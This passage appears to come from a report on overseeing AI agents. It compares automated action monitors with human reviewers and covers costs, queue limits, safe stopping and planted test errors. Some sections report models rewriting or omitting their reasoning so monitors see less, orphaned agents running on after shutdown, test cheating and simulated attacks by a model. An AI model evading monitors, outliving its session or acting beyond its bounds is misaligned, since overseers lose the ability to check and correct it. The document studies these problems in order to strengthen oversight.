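| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% of 142 actions | 19.8% of 111 |
| Auto mode, harm hidden in a tool (Wu and colleagues) | 62.7% of 102 tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of 102 |
| Caper, the same tasks | 7.8% of 102 tasks ended in harm | 1.0% of 102 |
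| Codex's reviewer, invented cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode and Caper with the same AI models. This makes the comparison fair, but the result does not show how auto mode performs with Anthropic's own models. They also designed Caper and the 102 dangerous tasks themselves, and no attacker tried to fool Caper. A malicious tool could, for example, run harmlessly in the sandbox and cause damage later.

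The rows differ enough that quoting a single miss rate for a monitor is risky. A company should test a monitor on the kinds of mistake its own agents make, including those made when the user's wishes are unclear.

### What automated monitors cost to run

Caper's typical decision took 3.2 seconds, and its AI use cost about $0.019 per task in one set of tests. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 tasks would cost about $190. Three minutes of a person's time costs €1.60 at the wage in the EU's cost study, so having a person spend three minutes checking each task once would cost about €16,000.

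Other systems may use more computing than their owners expect. One customer wrote on OpenAI's forum (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*) that the reviewing agent accounted for far more activity than the models they had chosen. This is a single report, but it is a reason to run a trial before setting a budget. None of these figures include the wages of people who build and test the monitor, update its rules and investigate its alarms.

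### How monitors compare with human reviewers

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers by hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

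Auto mode let through 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers' review to the monitor would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for the time it takes to approve every action.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer protecting real work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that users can skip approvals, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous cases Ji and colleagues used. But the difference is large, and it fits earlier evidence that people miss rare errors. Because the comparison is with people who approve requests one after another all day, it does not show that monitors outperform a specialist with time to investigate. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

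Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and an AI model classified which actions were harmful.

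### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Many monitors read an AI model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that this kind of oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

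AI companies have found the same problem. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports a test in which OpenAI instructed models to change how they wrote their reasoning. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, so a monitor would have been able to check only its actions.

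Researchers hope to avoid this problem by examining a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has turned towards tools for doing this, partly because it expects reading outputs and reasoning to catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy the tools.

A company that replaces reviewers with a monitor should expect to retest the monitor whenever the underlying model changes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. When UK AISI used its own monitor to count attempts by models to cheat in tests, it treated the results as minimum figures because the monitor could have missed some. Companies that report how few alarms their monitors raise should also allow for missed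 cases.

### Slowing the system when reviewers are full

A capacity limit prevents an AI system from producing more work than its reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the approval queue, the number of approvals per hour and the time spent on each case. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

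The framework gives no numbers, but an organisation can calculate its own. A reviewer who needs three minutes per case and should be busy no more than 70% of the time can handle 14 cases an hour, so two reviewers can handle 28. If agents make 60 requests an hour, the queue grows by 32 an hour, and after two hours a new request will wait more than two hours for an answer.

The reviewers could instead rush, spending at most two minutes on each case. The queue would stay short, so a manager who tracked only its age would see nothing wrong. The organisation therefore also needs to track approvals per hour, which would rise from 14 to 30 per reviewer, and dwell time, which would fall. To stay within the limit, it would have to hold its agents to 28 requests an hour, less than half of what they would otherwise make.

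*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a similar rule for institutions that receive large volumes of AI-written submissions. An institution might cap its examiners' review time at 100 hours a week. Anyone who exceeds their allowance would face an extra cost, which rises the further a submission goes over a set threshold. If a fair cost cannot reduce demand enough, the institution must use quotas or lotteries, or accept a growing backlog. The route for excess submissions can also become a bottleneck, because staff have to verify each user's identity.

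Neither proposal includes a trial. The arithmetic leaves little doubt that a limit prevents an endless backlog if managers enforce it, but nobody has measured whether they do so when it reduces output. Waymo's fixes after the San Francisco power cut mostly reduced requests or strengthened staffing, so its willingness to enforce a limit won't be tested until a surge is too large for its staff to handle.

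### Letting the system stop safely

A system that can stop safely when nobody answers does not need an immediate reply. Staffing one post around the clock takes 5.25 employees, compared with 1.25 for 40 hours a week, so an organisation whose agents can wait until working hours needs four fewer employees per post.

Agents that stop and wait for human help can be delayed when no one is working. An agent that stops at six on a Friday evening waits 63 hours for someone to return at nine on Monday. If 100 agents stop over the weekend and each needs three minutes of help, one person spends five hours clearing the queue. The delay is tolerable for agents drafting reports, but not for one halfway through transferring a hospital's records, because staff may be unable to use either the old system or the new one.

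Claude Code's auto mode stops after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session and prompts the user for instructions. If no user is present, it ends the process instead. Anthropic has not published how often this happens or how much work is lost.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents can keep running unsupervised after the agent that launched them has shut down. It recommends passing the shutdown signal on to them and setting time limits so that forgotten agents stop by themselves.

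Reversing an AI agent's harmful actions afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing them. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed an agent what it had changed and let it reverse the changes. In 36 of 102 dangerous tasks, the agent never reversed its changes, and 33 of these tasks ended in harm. In a separate set of 682 tasks, harm was slightly more common with the system (21.2%) than with no approval step (19.7%), because some harm, such as leaking a password, cannot be undone.

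### Planting errors to test reviewers

Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organisation adds to the work to see whether reviewers catch them. An established example is the use of fictitious threats, such as images of guns, in airport X-ray screening. An organisation that oversees AI agents first has to agree on which actions its reviewers should reject, whereas the correct response to an image of a gun is obvious.

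In Anthropic's experiment, which used the same method, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval records alone could not have shown this decline. An organisation could use such results to decide when reviewers should take a break or change tasks.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing reviewers on old cases as well as invented ones. Experts decide the right answers with plenty of time, and the organisation then compares reviewers' decisions under normal workloads with those answers. The framework also recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed task, which tests whether they can follow work that passes between several agents.

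Measuring a reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors. If the reviewer checks 100 outputs a day and two contain a planted error, this takes ten working weeks. The extra reviews take only six minutes a day, so most of the work is in writing realistic errors. Pooling the results of ten reviewers shortens this to a week, but can hide one person who approves everything.

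Planted errors may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. If one real output in 1,000 is wrong, planting two errors per 100 outputs makes errors about 20 times as common, which should make reviewers more willing to object, but they will also raise more false alarms. The effect depends on reviewers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and the organisation must ensure that approved planted errors never take effect. The method also measures only how well reviewers catch known kinds of failure, so a high score does not mean they would notice a new kind.

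### Whether better systems will need fewer overseers

There is a strong case that demand for human review will fall for routine approvals. The time people spend on them equals the number of actions multiplied by the share reviewed and the time per review. In the earlier example, reviewing 5% of 10,000 daily actions for three minutes each took 25 hours a day. If the number of actions grows tenfold and each review takes twice as long because the remaining cases are harder, the workload stays at 25 hours only if the share reviewed falls to 0.25%. In OpenAI's illustration, that share was already 0.03%.

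Newer models may also misbehave less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, according to Financial Express. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI cut radiologists' readings by 44%, which shows that careful measurement can confirm a large saving.

But fewer warnings could mean that a model behaves better or that monitors catch less, and Astra is harder to monitor. A model can also improve on average while a serious failure becomes more common. In one of UK AISI's tests, Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, though clearer instructions about what was out of bounds reduced Astra's rate substantially.

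Removing one kind of review can also increase the need for another. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though those customers may have been more productive anyway. Someone has to check the extra code or leave it to the automated reviewers that many companies now rely on.

The strongest argument that the need for human review will not fall is that the rarer a system's errors are, the more work it takes to check that it is as good as it seems. A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes about 150 hours of random checks when one output in 1,000 is wrong, but 1,500 hours when one in 10,000 is. Planted errors and targeted samples can reduce this work for known faults, but not for unexpected ones. Kasneci and Kasneci add that severe failures may be too rare to correct people's growing trust in a system, so managers could cut these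 checks just as they start to take longer.

Organisations will therefore probably need far fewer people to approve individual actions, but more time from specialists who test monitors, investigate alarms and search for unanticipated failures. A programmer who used to approve commands may not be able to do that work. Organisations should use some of what they save on approvals to train and pay people who can.
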